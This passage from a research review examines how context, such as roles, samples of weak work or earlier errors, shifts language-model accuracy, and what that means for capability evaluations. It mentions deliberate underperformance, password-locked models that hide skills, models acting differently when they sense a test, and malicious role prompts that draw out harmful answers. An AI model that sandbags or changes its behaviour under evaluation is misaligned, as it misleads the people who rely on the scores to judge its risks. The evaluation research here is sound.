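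The conversations with no stated age are a direct example of implicit persona adoption. Milička and colleagues conclude that they worked best overall for simulating an age group. GPT-3.5-turbo followed the expected curve well in these conversations, but GPT-4 was often too accurate. In the chocolate test, GPT-4 gave a high share of correct answers even when simulating a one-year-old. The researchers suspect that its post-training contributed to this, but the two models also differ in other ways.

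A model also needs skill to imitate a child's mistakes. In one reply, the simulated two-year-old correctly says "Cupboard!", and the model adds a note that a child of that age would wrongly expect Maxi to look where the chocolate was last left. The model had explained the theory correctly earlier in the conversation. The reply was supposed to show the child's mistake, but the model confused the wrong answer with the right one.

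These results limit what we can conclude from the small effects of explicit roles. A sentence that names an age or a level of education is only one piece of evidence about the author, and in ordinary text it is often written by someone other than the person it describes, such as a novelist or a psychologist. A hundred lines of a child's own speech are much more like the text that precedes a real child's answer. A strong implicit cue could therefore lower a model's skill level more than an explicit label does. The small effects of explicit roles are a reason for caution mainly about faint cues, such as a few typos or an odd chess position.

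### Simulated students who know too much

Teachers and software developers want simulated pupils who make realistic mistakes, to try out lessons and tutoring programs. This has produced a lot of evidence on low-skill roles. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) uses the term "competence leakage" for knowledge or reasoning that a simulated learner shows but should not have.

Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, compared six models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils on reading comprehension. They prompted each model to answer as a typical pupil of 10 or 11 would, and added that the pupil might not always be right. Half of the pupils served as the reference group and averaged 68.7%. The models scored between 95.6% and 98.5%, and within each family the more capable model was further from the children's results. Random guessing averaged only 37.8%, but its spread of scores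 was closer to the pupils' than any model's was.

The wording of the prompt may explain part of this. If 69% of pupils get a question right, the typical answer is the correct one, and a model that always gives it will score far above the average pupil. The models did not simply reproduce the pupils' probabilities. Balog and Bakken sampled answers at temperature 0.7, which somewhat favours likely answers, but with two options, a model that had learned the 69% rate would still be right only about 76% of the time, well below 95%.

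They matched the pupils more closely by limiting what the model could read when answering. In their system, the model first extracts a small number of statements from the text, then answers from those statements alone. Anything left out of the statements is unavailable to the model, so it no longer has to simulate not knowing it.

Role-played students can also do too badly. In *HACHIMI-II*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3.5-397B to imitate real students on several sets of questions. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, for the two sets with the largest mismatch.

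| Questions | Real students | Model told to answer as a student | Model predicting the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-grade mathematics, China | 83.1 | about 50 | 82.8 |
| Natural sciences, Brazilian school exam | 39.4 | about 82 | 38.4 |

A model of this size can presumably do third-grade mathematics almost perfectly, so the role seems to have lowered its score a lot, to below that of the real children. On the harder exam, the same kind of role left the model's score far above the real students' scores. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the level depends on the model and the prompt, not on the student. Neither they nor Balog and Bakken compare these scores with the same model's scores without a role, so the exact size of each drop is unknown.

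For the last column, the model is told to read the student's earlier results and predict in the third person what that student will do next, rather than play the student. In one problem, a child walks 300 metres at 10 metres per minute and returns at 15. The correct average speed is 12, because the child covers 600 metres in 50 minutes. The model predicted that the student would average the two speeds and answer 12.5. The real student did get the problem wrong, whereas the model answered 12 under every role-play prompt.

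Jiang and colleagues argue that a model playing a student has to suppress what it knows, while a model predicting the student's answers can use that knowledge to work out where the student will go wrong. This resembles Maia-2, which still represented threats on the board when it played like a beginner. But the new method matches averages much better than individual answers. It agreed with the real students on 75% of the Chinese questions, while always predicting a correct answer would have agreed on about 83%. On the Brazilian exam it agreed on 63%, compared with about 61% for always predicting a wrong answer.

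Models also fail to feign ignorance completely when no answer is right or wrong. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked models to simulate people rating real items and matching "twins", designed so that a person who had never heard of the real item should rate both alike. Models from two families still rated well-liked real items differently from their twins, even when the prompt stated that the person had never heard of the real item. The result depends on how well each twin matches its original, and the researchers say that ratings from real people who don't know the items are still necessary.

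*StudentSim* (2026) reviews work in which teachers also find simulated students too attentive, too sophisticated in their language and inconsistent from one turn to the next. Telling a model to play a weak student can therefore change some parts of its performance and leave others at its usual level.

### Less room above than below

Most of these results fit a simple asymmetry, in which roles lower accuracy more readily than they raise it. The formula from the first section predicts this if post-training has already made the default character competent. Suppose that the model gives probability w to a strong author, who is right with probability s, and the rest to a weak author, who is right with probability q. Its expected accuracy is then

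ws + (1 − w)q

Suppose a model assigns probability w to a strong author, whose accuracy is s, and probability 1 − w to a weak author, whose accuracy is q. An expert role that makes the model certain the author is strong raises its accuracy by (1 − w)(s − q), and a novice role that makes it certain the author is weak lowers it by w(s − q). With the invented values w = 0.95, s = 90% and q = 40%, the default accuracy is 87.5%. The expert role would add 2.5 percentage points, and the novice role would subtract 47.5. If w were 0.5, as it might be in a base model, each role would change the accuracy by 25 points.

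The Professor Smith prompt raised truthful answers by about 20 points in the TruthfulQA experiment, while expert roles do little for newer chat models. The older model had not been through the post-training that now makes a careful, knowledgeable answer the default, which may explain the difference. An expert role also can't supply facts that the model never learned. Milička and colleagues expect a faithful imitation of an expert to include human limitations, so the role might even make answers worse in a field where the model is already better than human experts.

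Researchers usually find a much smaller loss from novice roles than the calculation predicts. Scores for the six levels of education span only about 3.5 points, and the simulated Norwegian pupils made hardly any mistakes. Post-training seems to make a strong author likely at the start. It also seems to make the model less likely to write wrong answers when a prompt describes a weak author, probably because developers reward correct answers in many different contexts.

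Small losses from a novice role may come partly from the added text itself, since names, favourite colours and an instruction to be logical all lowered accuracy without implying a weak author. A good control would be a role of the same length with an irrelevant detail. Only the additional loss from the novice role would be evidence that the model had adopted a lower skill level.

### Where the default character sits

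If a model's default character already performs near the model's best, the model might lose skill by moving away from that character. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the default character in the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote prompts for 275 roles, including consultant, teenager and ghost, and had each model answer the same 240 questions in each role. Another model judged whether each answer was fully, partly or not at all in character. For each role, the researchers averaged the activations over the text of the fully in-character answers and, separately, over the text of the partly in-character ones, so one role could have two vectors. This gave 377 to 463 vectors, depending on the model.

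They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant. The models' ordinary answers lay very close to the consultant end of this direction, but well inside the range of the other roles on the next nine. The researchers defined the assistant axis as the average activation in ordinary answers minus the average over all fully played roles.

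Steering along this axis changed how the models responded to roles. When the researchers pushed Qwen away from the Assistant and told it that it was an economist, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Without the push, it said it was a language model from Alibaba. Pushing the models towards the Assistant made them less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt assigned them a malicious character.

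A model can also drift from its default without an assigned role. Lu and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The activations stayed close to the Assistant in conversations about coding and writing. They moved far along the axis, away from the Assistant, when the conversation resembled therapy or the user pressed the model to reflect on its own nature. Requests for a particular literary voice had a similar effect.

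The latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but it predicted the change from the previous reply poorly. The position seems to depend more on what the user has just written than on the previous reply's position. If so, a mathematics question late in an emotional conversation may bring the model most of the way back to its default, though the study did not test this.

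To stop the drift, the researchers developed activation capping. Let h be the activation at one layer, v the assistant axis scaled to length 1, and τ a chosen minimum. When h·v falls below τ, the program replaces h with

h' = h + (τ − h·v)v

This raises the reading along the axis to exactly τ and leaves the rest of h unchanged. If the reading is already at least τ, the program does nothing. They applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

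Capping reduced harmful answers to prompts that assigned malicious roles by nearly 60% according to the paper, or roughly 50% according to Anthropic's summary. Overall performance did not fall on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some scores rose slightly. The researchers had compared many settings and chosen one that preserved these scores, so performance might fall with another setting or on another test.

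They set τ near the average reading for ordinary answers, so the cap probably affected many answers on the capability tests too. The scores hardly rose, which fits the idea that the default character is already close to its best on such questions. But none of the tests put a novice role or a long emotional conversation before the question, so they can't show whether drift lowers skill or whether capping would restore it.

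Distance from the Assistant also doesn't measure incompetence. The angel and demon roles, for instance, are about equally far from it, but the demon gives more harmful answers. In Qwen and Llama, "amateur" and "teenager" stand out mainly on the second direction of variation, which is separate from the one that resembles the assistant axis. Capping a model's movement along the axis might therefore leave an amateur's level of skill unchanged. Researchers could check this by assigning novice roles before a mathematics test and comparing the effect of capping with that of a steering vector made from correct and incorrect solutions.

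## Which cases show an inferred level and which have another cause

When someone changes the text before a problem, a model's score can fall for at least five reasons. The model may have inferred a less skilled author, lost track of the problem, copied a pattern from the text, relied on a false statement in it, or adapted its answer to the reader. Each cause should produce different errors, so we can learn more about the cause from the errors than from the score.

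### The errors each cause should produce

If a model has inferred that the author is weak, it should make the mistakes weak authors make. In chess these are mostly legal moves that lose pieces, and in programming they are bugs that let a program run but make it fail in some cases. The errors should also spread to unrelated work, because people who are careless in one task are often careless in others. A researcher could test this by putting letters with spelling mistakes before a sum, with equally unusual but competent text as a control. Codex came closest to showing this spread when it wrote worse code after buggy solutions to other problems, but the solutions and the task were both code. In the 400-step ledger, one model wrote thousands of wrong counts without clearly getting worse at the sums beside them.

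A model that has lost track of the problem should make errors that few people would make while looking at the board, such as moving a piece that isn't there. Showing it the current board should then recover most of the lost performance, but should help a model that is imitating a weak player much less. Some of the poor chess by chat models fits this explanation. The forum user Rauno cites tests by Karvonen in which GPT-4 lost many of its games against GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct by proposing illegal moves. Willison reports that examples and a repeated move list brought GPT-4o almost up to GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct's level. But reading the board correctly isn't enough to play well. In *ChessArena*, GPT-4.1 and two other models were good at reading the pieces from a FEN code, yet their play still had a lot of room for improvement.

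A model that is copying should reproduce the particular mistake in its context, and should reproduce correct material just as readily, as happened in the experiments with planted answers. Planting a correct but unusual solution therefore helps show whether a model is copying or has inferred a low level.

If a model has accepted a false premise, its later steps should follow correctly from it, and correcting the premise should end the errors. The ledger count fits this pattern, since it stayed exactly ten too high until reminders arrived. A false premise probably also explains much of models' failure to complete programs in which researchers had reversed an operator.

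Adapting answers to an audience should not make them less accurate. Questions with one right answer can test this if refusals are counted separately. Claude 3 Opus gave more wrong answers to less educated foreign users even on the questions it didn't refuse, so it did more than simplify. It also sometimes wrote as if it were the uneducated user, so part of the drop in accuracy plausibly comes from the model inferring a skill level from the prompt and answering at that level.

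### Three tests of rising strength

The simplest test is to keep the problem the same and change only the text around it. If the score falls, the problem's difficulty can't be the reason, but any of the five causes could be.

Even when the chess position is fixed, the earlier moves contain information about more than the players' level. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes Maia-3, a model trained to predict human moves. A full description of a position, including castling rights and a few other details, is enough to find the best move. Yet Maia-3, which already used both players' ratings, predicted moves substantially better when it also received the seven previous positions. Extending the history to 31 positions brought no significant further gain. Monroe and colleagues point out that people follow plans and reveal weaknesses, which can make their next moves easier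 to predict. A strange history may therefore change a model's move because it suggests a different plan, with no change in the estimated level.

A stronger test is to check whether the model's activations represent a low skill level when the context lowers its score. Even if they do, that level may not have caused the drop, because a network can contain information that it doesn't use. A probe of the activations may also be picking up simple patterns of moves that vary with skill. Zhong and colleagues estimated players' levels by checking which of seven simple models gave a game's moves the highest probability, and none of these models represented the board.

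The strongest of the three tests is to change the inferred skill level in the model's activations and see whether performance recovers. The researcher also has to check that the change didn't help in some other way, such as by correcting the model's representation of the board.

| Case | Score falls on a fixed problem | Low level readable in activations | Changing that level restores performance |
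|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, absurd game histories | shown | not tried | not tried |
| Chess-GPT, random openings | not tried | shown, with doubts | shown in part |
| Maia-2, low rating | shown | level is an input | level is an input |
| LLM Chess, random opponent | not shown | not tried | not tried |
| Codex, buggy examples | shown | not tried | not tried |
| Running totals, wrong earlier answers | shown without thinking, not shown with it | not tried | not tried |
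| Planted wrong answers | shown | not tried | not tried |
| Claude 3 Opus, biographies of users | shown | not tried | not tried |
| LLaMa2Chat-13B, user's education | not tried | shown for the user only | not tried for accuracy |
| Novice roles | shown, often small | not tried | not tried |

Most of the cases have passed only the simplest test. Jiao and colleagues restored better moves in Maia-2 at a low rating by changing how the network used its knowledge, without changing the rating itself.

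### How close Chess-GPT comes

Chess-GPT comes closest to passing all three tests. Random openings lowered its win rate, a probe classified almost all of these games as low-skill, and adding a skill vector recovered about half of the loss. In *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, Karvonen calls this recovery "very strong evidence" that the models were predicting weak players.

The main rival explanation is that the vector helped the network keep track of the board. The network does use its internal representation of the board. When Karvonen erased a piece from the larger model's activations but left the game record unchanged, 92.0% of the model's moves were legal on a board without that piece, compared with 40.5% without the intervention.

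However, the layers in which Karvonen added the skill vector make it less likely that the vector worked by repairing the model's representation of the board. In the larger model, the board probes reach their full accuracy around layer 12 of 16. A vector taken from the skill probe and added only in layers 13 to 15 raised the win rate after random openings from 16.7% to 42.2%, almost as high as the 43.2% he got with his best vector, which he added in layers 11 to 15. The network has normally finished working out the board by layer 13, so the vector probably affected the choice of move. But Karvonen measured the board probes in ordinary games, and the network may need more layers after random moves. The smaller model can't help separate the two explanations, because the layers he steered overlap with those in which it works out the board.

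Chess-GPT hasn't passed the fixed-problem test because random openings change the position as well as the history. Researchers could run that test by giving the model Carlini's pairs of real and absurd histories that end in the same position. They could then read the board and the skill level from the activations, add the skill vector, and see which reading changes as the moves improve. The model and its code are public, so researchers could run all three tests in one experiment.

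Comparing networks with different training data is another way to separate the two explanations. Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Masters*, compared the larger Chess-GPT with three networks of the same size trained only on players rated below 1000, 1300 or 1500. If random openings hurt play by suggesting weak players, they should hurt the network trained on players below 1000 much less, because it had few better players to imitate. If they hurt play by disrupting the board, all four networks should play worse. The comparison should use illegal moves and the quality of legal ones rather than wins, because the weakest network may win few games even without random openings.

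The same study suggests that an inferred level explains little of Chess-GPT's weakness in normal games. Frisoni and colleagues further trained copies of the model, each on the moves of a single grandmaster. Every copy became stronger than the original but scored only around 0.6 points per game against Stockfish's weakest setting. A network this small can't play like a grandmaster even when it has learned to imitate one. This agrees with the small gain of 2.7 percentage points from Karvonen's vector in normal games.

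### Where the cases differ

Chess-GPT, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct and Codex continued a text without reasoning first, and the bad moves or bugs in it came at least partly from the player or author whose work they were continuing. The models in LLM Chess were mostly assistants, the prompt told them they were professionals, and some could reason before each move. Only their opponent played badly. These differences occur together, so we can't tell from this comparison which of them protects a model.

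If a model infers its skill level from the prompt, its own earlier errors should hurt its performance more than a user's errors do. But in tests with planted wrong answers, a wrong suggestion by the user did about as much harm as two wrong assistant turns in GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more in Claude Sonnet 4.6. This is another reason to attribute the losses from planted answers to copying or deference.

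A stated level may also have a different effect from an inferred one. Maia-2 learned from millions of chess games to play worse when given a low rating, whereas assistants told to answer as schoolchildren often remain far too accurate. But GPT-3.5-turbo matched a child's level well when given a long sample of real conversation that never stated the child's age.

Thinking removed the effect of earlier errors on running totals in the Qwen3 models, but we can't tell from this what caused the effect. More thinking helps even when the rest of the prompt stays the same. When Kolasani and colleagues raised o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to medium, its blunders against the random mover fell from 11.2% to 4.2% of moves. Thinking may help a model calculate, but it also adds careful-looking text to the context, which could raise the inferred level. Researchers could separate these effects by inserting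 careful reasoning about an unrelated problem. If accuracy recovered, that would suggest that careful-looking text helps even when it doesn't contain the needed calculation.

### What would count against the persona account

The persona selection model is hard to refute with wrong answers, because it allows for both mistakes that the text's author intended and mistakes that the author couldn't avoid. Nearly any ordinary mistake could be one of these. Marks and colleagues say that a mistake would count against the model only if the text served some other purpose, such as carrying a hidden message.

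Marks and colleagues describe a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 3 + 5 = 8. It concluded in its thinking that the sum was correct, then answered that it was incorrect, and then reversed itself again. They suggest that the network was combining a habit of answering "no" to simple mathematical questions with the trait of being helpful and knowledgeable. They may be right, but one can find a pair of traits to fit almost any contradiction after the fact.

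The inferred-level account of skill can be refuted only if researchers state its predictions before the experiment. They would first confirm that the model can solve the problems under a good prompt, to rule out inability. If the account is right, a sample of weak work should then lead the model to make the errors of people at that level, not just more of its usual ones. Other skills should fall along with the one shown in the sample, and enough evidence of a competent author should restore them. If accuracy fell only in the kind of work that contained the mistakes, or if signs of competence made no difference, the account would be wrong about that case.

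In a partial test of whether a model's play looks human, twelve chess players rated at least 1700 couldn't reliably tell Harini and colleagues' system, LLAMIA, from a human opponent. But a system could pass that test while making the mistakes of the wrong level. Asking the players to estimate their opponent's rating, and comparing their estimates with the rating in the prompt, would test the account's prediction more directly.

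An inferred low level is also different from deliberate underperformance, in which a model does badly because a low score serves some aim. Marks and colleagues describe an agent as something that prefers some outcomes to others, works out what its actions would lead to, and acts to get the outcome it prefers. Deliberate underperformance needs something like this, but level inference needs only a prediction of how the text is likely to continue. Chess-GPT is a small network trained only to predict game records, so there is no reason to think it wants to lose. The score alone doesn't show which cause is at work, but a loss caused by level inference should depend on how skilled the context looks, while a deliberate loss should depend on what the model stands to gain from a low score.

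## What this does to a capability score, and how to measure in spite of it

An evaluator usually has to report a score long before anyone knows why the model made its mistakes. The score estimates the model's accuracy averaged over the prompts in the test. If p(c) is the accuracy with context c, and w(c) is the share of test items that come with that context, the expected score is

score = Σ_c w(c) × p(c)

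The test's designers set these weights, often without meaning to. Capability is closer to the highest p(c) that a good prompt could produce. The score is an average, which can't exceed its highest term, so it looks like a lower bound on capability. But a score can still be too high for other reasons. On 100 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 70% will get 75 or more right about one time in six by luck. If each question has four options, a model that can answer 20% of the questions and picks at random on the rest will score about 40%. There is also contamination, where a model was trained on the test and may reproduce answers it couldn't have worked out.

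*New Report*, published by the US standards institute NIST in February 2026, describes a similar ambiguity. A benchmark score can estimate accuracy on the benchmark's fixed questions or on the larger population of questions like them. The estimate for the population is less certain, so a difference between two models can be statistically significant for the fixed questions but not for the population. Similarly, one model can outscore another with the wording the evaluators happened to choose but not with prompts that other people would write.

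### How a ranking can reverse

Suppose model A gets 80% of items right in a neutral context and 40% when the context contains cues of low skill. Model B gets 70% either way. Which model scores higher depends on how many of the test's items carry such cues.

| Items with low-skill cues | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 80% | 70% |
| 10% | 76% | 70% |
| 25% | 70% | 70% |
| 50% | 60% | 70% |

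A scores higher when fewer than a quarter of the items carry the cues, and B scores higher when more than a quarter do, although neither model has changed. At exactly a quarter, their scores are equal, even though A is better on prompts without the cues and much worse on prompts with them.

These figures are invented, but the user biographies that Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested had a comparable effect on a real gap between two models. GPT-4 led Claude 3 Opus on the SciQ science questions by 0.6 percentage points with no biography, and by 26.1 points when the biography described a less educated Iranian.

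A cue that affected all models equally would leave their order alone. NIST's statistical approach can be extended to separate the two cases. It estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers, which NIST demonstrated with 22 models on three benchmarks. Adding a term for context would give

log-odds of a correct answer = ability(m) − difficulty(i) + effect(m, c)

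for model m, item i and context c. In the example, and treating all items as equally difficult, the effect of the low-skill cues is −1.79 for A and 0 for B. If the effect is the same for every model, the ranking doesn't depend on the context. A benchmark that uses only one context can't estimate the effect at all.

### Where the cues come from

Evaluators put solved examples before the question to show the expected format, especially when they test base models. The Codex experiment showed that subtle bugs in such examples lower the quality of the program the model writes next. The same examples often precede every item, so one bad example can affect the whole test. The examples therefore need as much checking as the answer key.

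In games and negotiations, the other side's moves become part of the model's context. LLM Chess found little evidence that a weak opponent makes a model play much worse, but a base model that continues a full game record may be more susceptible to this effect.

Tests of conversation often have a second language model play the user. If the designers make this user realistic by adding typos, dialect or a mention of limited schooling, they change the context of every answer. They may want to do this, but they can then no longer compare the score with one from the bare questions.

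Debugging tests have to contain flawed code, so evaluators can't remove every flaw. They can put the same bug in a tidy file and in a carelessly written one with misspelt comments and confusing names, then compare how often the model fixes it.

Long agent tasks are the hardest case because the model writes much of its own context. An early mistake stays in the context for later steps, and self-conditioning can then lead to more mistakes. The weights w(c) therefore differ between models even on the same test. A small difference in early errors could grow into a large difference in final scores, which would exaggerate the difference in skill at any single step.

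### How much scores move anyway

If any rewording of the prompt would have lowered the score, a drop after a low-skill cue means little. Older results suggested that variation from rewording could be very large. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, cites 2023 work by Sclar and colleagues in which format changes moved the accuracy of open models by up to 76 percentage points. It also cites an Anthropic post with a more ordinary figure of about 5 points for a change such as labelling the options (1) instead of (A).

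Some of this variation comes from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. Much of the apparent sensitivity to the prompt came from scoring methods that rejected correct answers because of unexpected wording. When another language model judged the answers, the scores varied much less and the ranking of the models was steadier.

But a judge is also a language model with a prompt. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded the judge's instructions and found that the effect on rankings depended heavily on the task. The effect was severe when judges rated the correctness of answers to SQuAD v2, a reading test, where models changed rank in 43.3% of comparisons between prompts. The average rank correlation, Kendall's τ, was 0.18. If there are no ties, this means two wordings put a given pair of models in the same order only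 59% of the time, compared with 50% for random orders. The judges' agreement with humans barely changed, so agreement with humans doesn't guarantee a stable ranking.

Lenient scoring also can't remove all the variation, because models sometimes change the answer itself. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), 15% to 30% of questions received at least two different answers when the researchers paraphrased them. Some of these changes may not be due to the wording, since models can give different answers to the same prompt.

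*AlienBench* (2026), a test of how novel models' outputs are, shows a good way to report how much scores vary with the prompt's wording, so that readers can judge how much weight a small lead deserves. It gives every model's average score under six wordings of one prompt, and the rank correlation between the models' scores for each pair of wordings. The correlations ranged from 0.58 to 0.97, with a median of 0.75. Mistral Large 4 scored 5.16 with the original wording and 7.97 with another.

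None of these rewordings was designed to suggest a weak or strong author, so they are a useful control for a cue that does suggest one. If neutral rewordings move a model's score by five points, a five-point drop after a sample of careless writing isn't evidence that the model inferred a skill level from the writing. A model with a high average score can still do badly with some wordings. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) describes work by Cao and colleagues in which even strong models did substantially worse with their worst wording, which was often impossible to predict.

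### Changing the cue and keeping the problem

To measure the effect of a cue, an evaluator can ask the same questions, with the same wording, in several contexts, such as a neutral prompt, a sample of competent work, a sample of weak work, and irrelevant text of the same length. The evaluator then reports the accuracy in each context, not just the average, along with how much accuracy varies under neutral rewordings of the questions. The chess experiment proposed earlier, with strong and random opponents, is a version of this design.

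Using the same items in every context also reduces the number needed. To detect a drop from about 70% to 65% with 80% power, an evaluator would need roughly 1,400 items per context if each context had its own items. If every item appears in both contexts and only 15% of items change between right and wrong, about 460 are enough. A few dozen would be enough to detect an effect as large as model A's.

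When the cues are in the history of a conversation or task, the evaluator can remove them or restart without that history. With an agent, the evaluator could save the files partway through a run, then continue from them once with the full history and once with a short factual summary. If the agent does better with the summary, something in the history was lowering its performance. The evaluator needs to check the summary against the files, because a false count in it would carry over into the restarted run.

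Running the same conversation many times is no substitute. Nam and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each of 50 GPQA Diamond questions and scored their variety from 0 (always the same option) to 2 (all four options equally common). For Gemma-2-9B, the score fell from 0.86 with the question alone to 0.46 after two wrong assistant turns, 0.20 after five and 0 after ten. An evaluator who took agreement between runs as a sign of reliability would have been most confident in the answers given after ten wrong turns, when the context had done the most harm.

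Running the test with thinking on and off shows whether the extra reasoning protects the model from the effect of a low-skill context. Thinking often raises accuracy in every context, so the evaluator should check whether it narrows the gap between scores in the neutral and low-skill contexts. The gap can also narrow because both scores are near 100%, in which case the test needs harder items. A smaller gap matters to people who will use the model with thinking on, even if finding the cause requires the tests in the previous section.

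Cleaning a prompt until it is perfectly tidy and phrased like an expert's might suggest to the model that it is being tested, a side effect that evaluators can't fully control. *Best Practice* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union, warns that models may behave differently when something in the input suggests a test. It advises evaluators to report any case in which a model remarks that it is being tested, but adds that a model may have noticed even if it doesn't say so.

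### What a little training can reveal

When no prompt brings out a skill that a model has, fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, can help. The classic demonstration is *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). Greenblatt and colleagues deliberately hid skills by training a model to give a strong model's answers when the prompt began and ended with the password "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", and a weak model's answers otherwise. Of the training prompts with weak answers, 20% had no password and 80% had a wrong one, such as "Swordfish are the best fish."

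The result is an artificial version of level inference, in which one sentence determines whether the model writes like a strong author or a weak one. Greenblatt and colleagues then tried to recover the strong performance without the password, and fine-tuning on a few good solutions was often enough. A few examples can't normally teach a difficult skill, so a large gain from them suggests that the model already had it.

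A control makes the inference safer. An evaluator can fine-tune a model known to lack the skill on the same examples, then subtract that model's gain, which reflects what the examples teach by themselves. Without a control, a gain after longer training could come from the examples or from skill the model already had. Jiao and colleagues had to run several further checks to argue that Maia-2's retrained output layers were using knowledge already in the network.

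If fine-tuning fails, the skill may still be there, as the forum post on gpt-3.5-turbo's chess concluded. Password-locked models are also probably easier to unlock than models that perform at a low level for many reasons, because researchers hid the locked skill behind one simple rule. *The Elicitation Game* introduces another way to train models with password-protected skills, to compare methods of recovering those skills. It notes that people have sometimes discovered a model's abilities long after its release.

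Evaluators can also use password-locked models to check their own methods. METR (2024), a research organisation that measures how well AI models work autonomously, suggests running the whole test procedure on one. If the procedure misses a skill that somebody hid, its failure to find a skill in another model is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

### Choosing the best prompt can flatter a model

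So far the danger has been a score that is too low. An evaluator who searches for better prompts runs the opposite risk. Suppose the evaluator tries ten prompts on the same 100 items, the model's true accuracy is 0.70 with each of them, and the errors are independent. Each score has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or 0.046. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best prompt will score about

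0.70 + 1.54 × 0.046 = 0.77

The seven extra points are luck. If a rival model with the same ability gets only one prompt, it will appear seven points worse. In practice the errors are correlated across prompts, because some items are hard whatever the prompt. A correlation of 0.5 between the scores reduces the inflation to about five points. With 1,000 items and independent errors, it is about two points.

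Real prompts differ in accuracy, but on a small test most of the highest-scoring prompt's lead can still be luck. If the true accuracies of the ten prompts have a standard deviation of three points, the highest-scoring prompt on 100 items will appear 8.4 points better than the average prompt but will really be about 2.5 points better.

Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, show how unreliable the choice of best prompt can be. They compared 20 prompts on three small open models, using five random samples of 50, 100 or 200 questions from MMLU and from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With 200 MMLU questions, each of the five samples gave a different best prompt for Mistral 7B. For Qwen2.5 7B, the rank correlation between samples was 0.86, yet four different prompts came first. Clearly bad prompts stayed at the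 bottom. The instability was mostly among the good prompts, where a wrong choice makes little difference, but it still makes the top prompt's score a poor estimate.

Du and colleagues propose choosing the prompt with the highest lower bound,

average score − z × σ / √K

where σ is the standard deviation of the prompt's scores over K samples and z sets the penalty for variation. They tested each choice on a sample that had played no part in it. In the 18 combinations of model, test and sample size, this rule did better than choosing the highest average six times, worse four times and equally well eight times. The largest gain, from 22.8% to 31.2%, came with only 50 questions and scores that varied widely. The evidence for the rule is therefore weak, but testing the choice on a different sample is sound whichever rule the evaluator uses.

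If the evaluator chooses the prompt on one set of items and scores it on another, luck on the first set doesn't raise the expected score on the second, which in the example is 0.70 again. The International Network calls failing to separate these sets one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests using two to five items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, but notes that the absolute numbers matter more than the percentages.

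On a test with 100 items, this leaves so few for the final score that its margin of error is about ±18 points. An evaluator with a small test could instead divide it into five parts, choose a prompt using four of them, score the model with that prompt on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used once for scoring. The average of the five scores draws on every item, but it estimates how the model scores under this method of choosing prompts rather than with any single prompt.

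Repeating failed runs can inflate a score in the same way. A model that succeeds 70% of the time will reach 91% if the evaluator gives it a second try after every failure. METR's guidelines allow evaluators to fix a failure during the final test and rerun the task, or even to count the failure as a success. But they restrict this mainly to "spurious" failures, such as a truncated prompt or a needless refusal, which have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. They also call for a written explanation of each remaining failure, so a third party can check the decisions.

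Some failures caused by context fit this category. METR's examples include a model that wrongly assumes it is only an assistant and leaves part of the work to a human, and one that mistakes a hard task for an error in the instructions. A model that works carelessly because its history looks careless could also fit, if a standard clean-up fixes the problem on all tasks. If the clean-up also deletes information the model needs on other tasks, the failure looks more like what METR calls a trade-off. The evaluator may then fix it during the final test as well, or look for a fix on separate development tasks and count any failures that remain in the final test. METR describes its categories as informed guesses that it hasn't tested experimentally.

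### When the best score matters and when the typical one does

A test for dangerous capabilities needs to measure what someone could get the model to do. A person who wants help with a cyberattack can try many prompts, and anyone who obtains the model's weights can fine-tune it. METR also argues for active elicitation because a developer might have adjusted a model to fail the particular tasks in a test. In METR's example protocol, the standard for elicitation is whether another team could rapidly and predictably improve the score. If another team could, the score reflects a weak prompt or a poor set of tools.

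According to *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in July 2025, research suggests that better elicitation can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. The Institute's researchers set a baseline, run a pilot study, guard against leaks from the test data, and report the methods that failed as well as those that worked. Reporting the failures also lets readers see how many prompts the best one was chosen from.

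A test of a product should measure the accuracy its users will get, so the weights w(c) should match the contexts those users supply, including their typos, half-finished drafts and long conversations. Cleaning the prompts would be a mistake, because the test would no longer reflect what users actually write. The evaluator should also report accuracy separately for each group of users, because an average can hide a group that gets poor results. For example, if 10% of users get 40% accuracy and the rest get 80%, the average is 76%.

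The International Network recommends using average accuracy to measure typical performance and worst-case figures to assess risk. The worst case depends on the harm. If the danger is that a model could help someone build a weapon, the worst case is the highest score any prompt can produce. If the danger is that a medical chatbot gives bad advice to patients who write poorly, the worst case is the lowest score for any group of patients.

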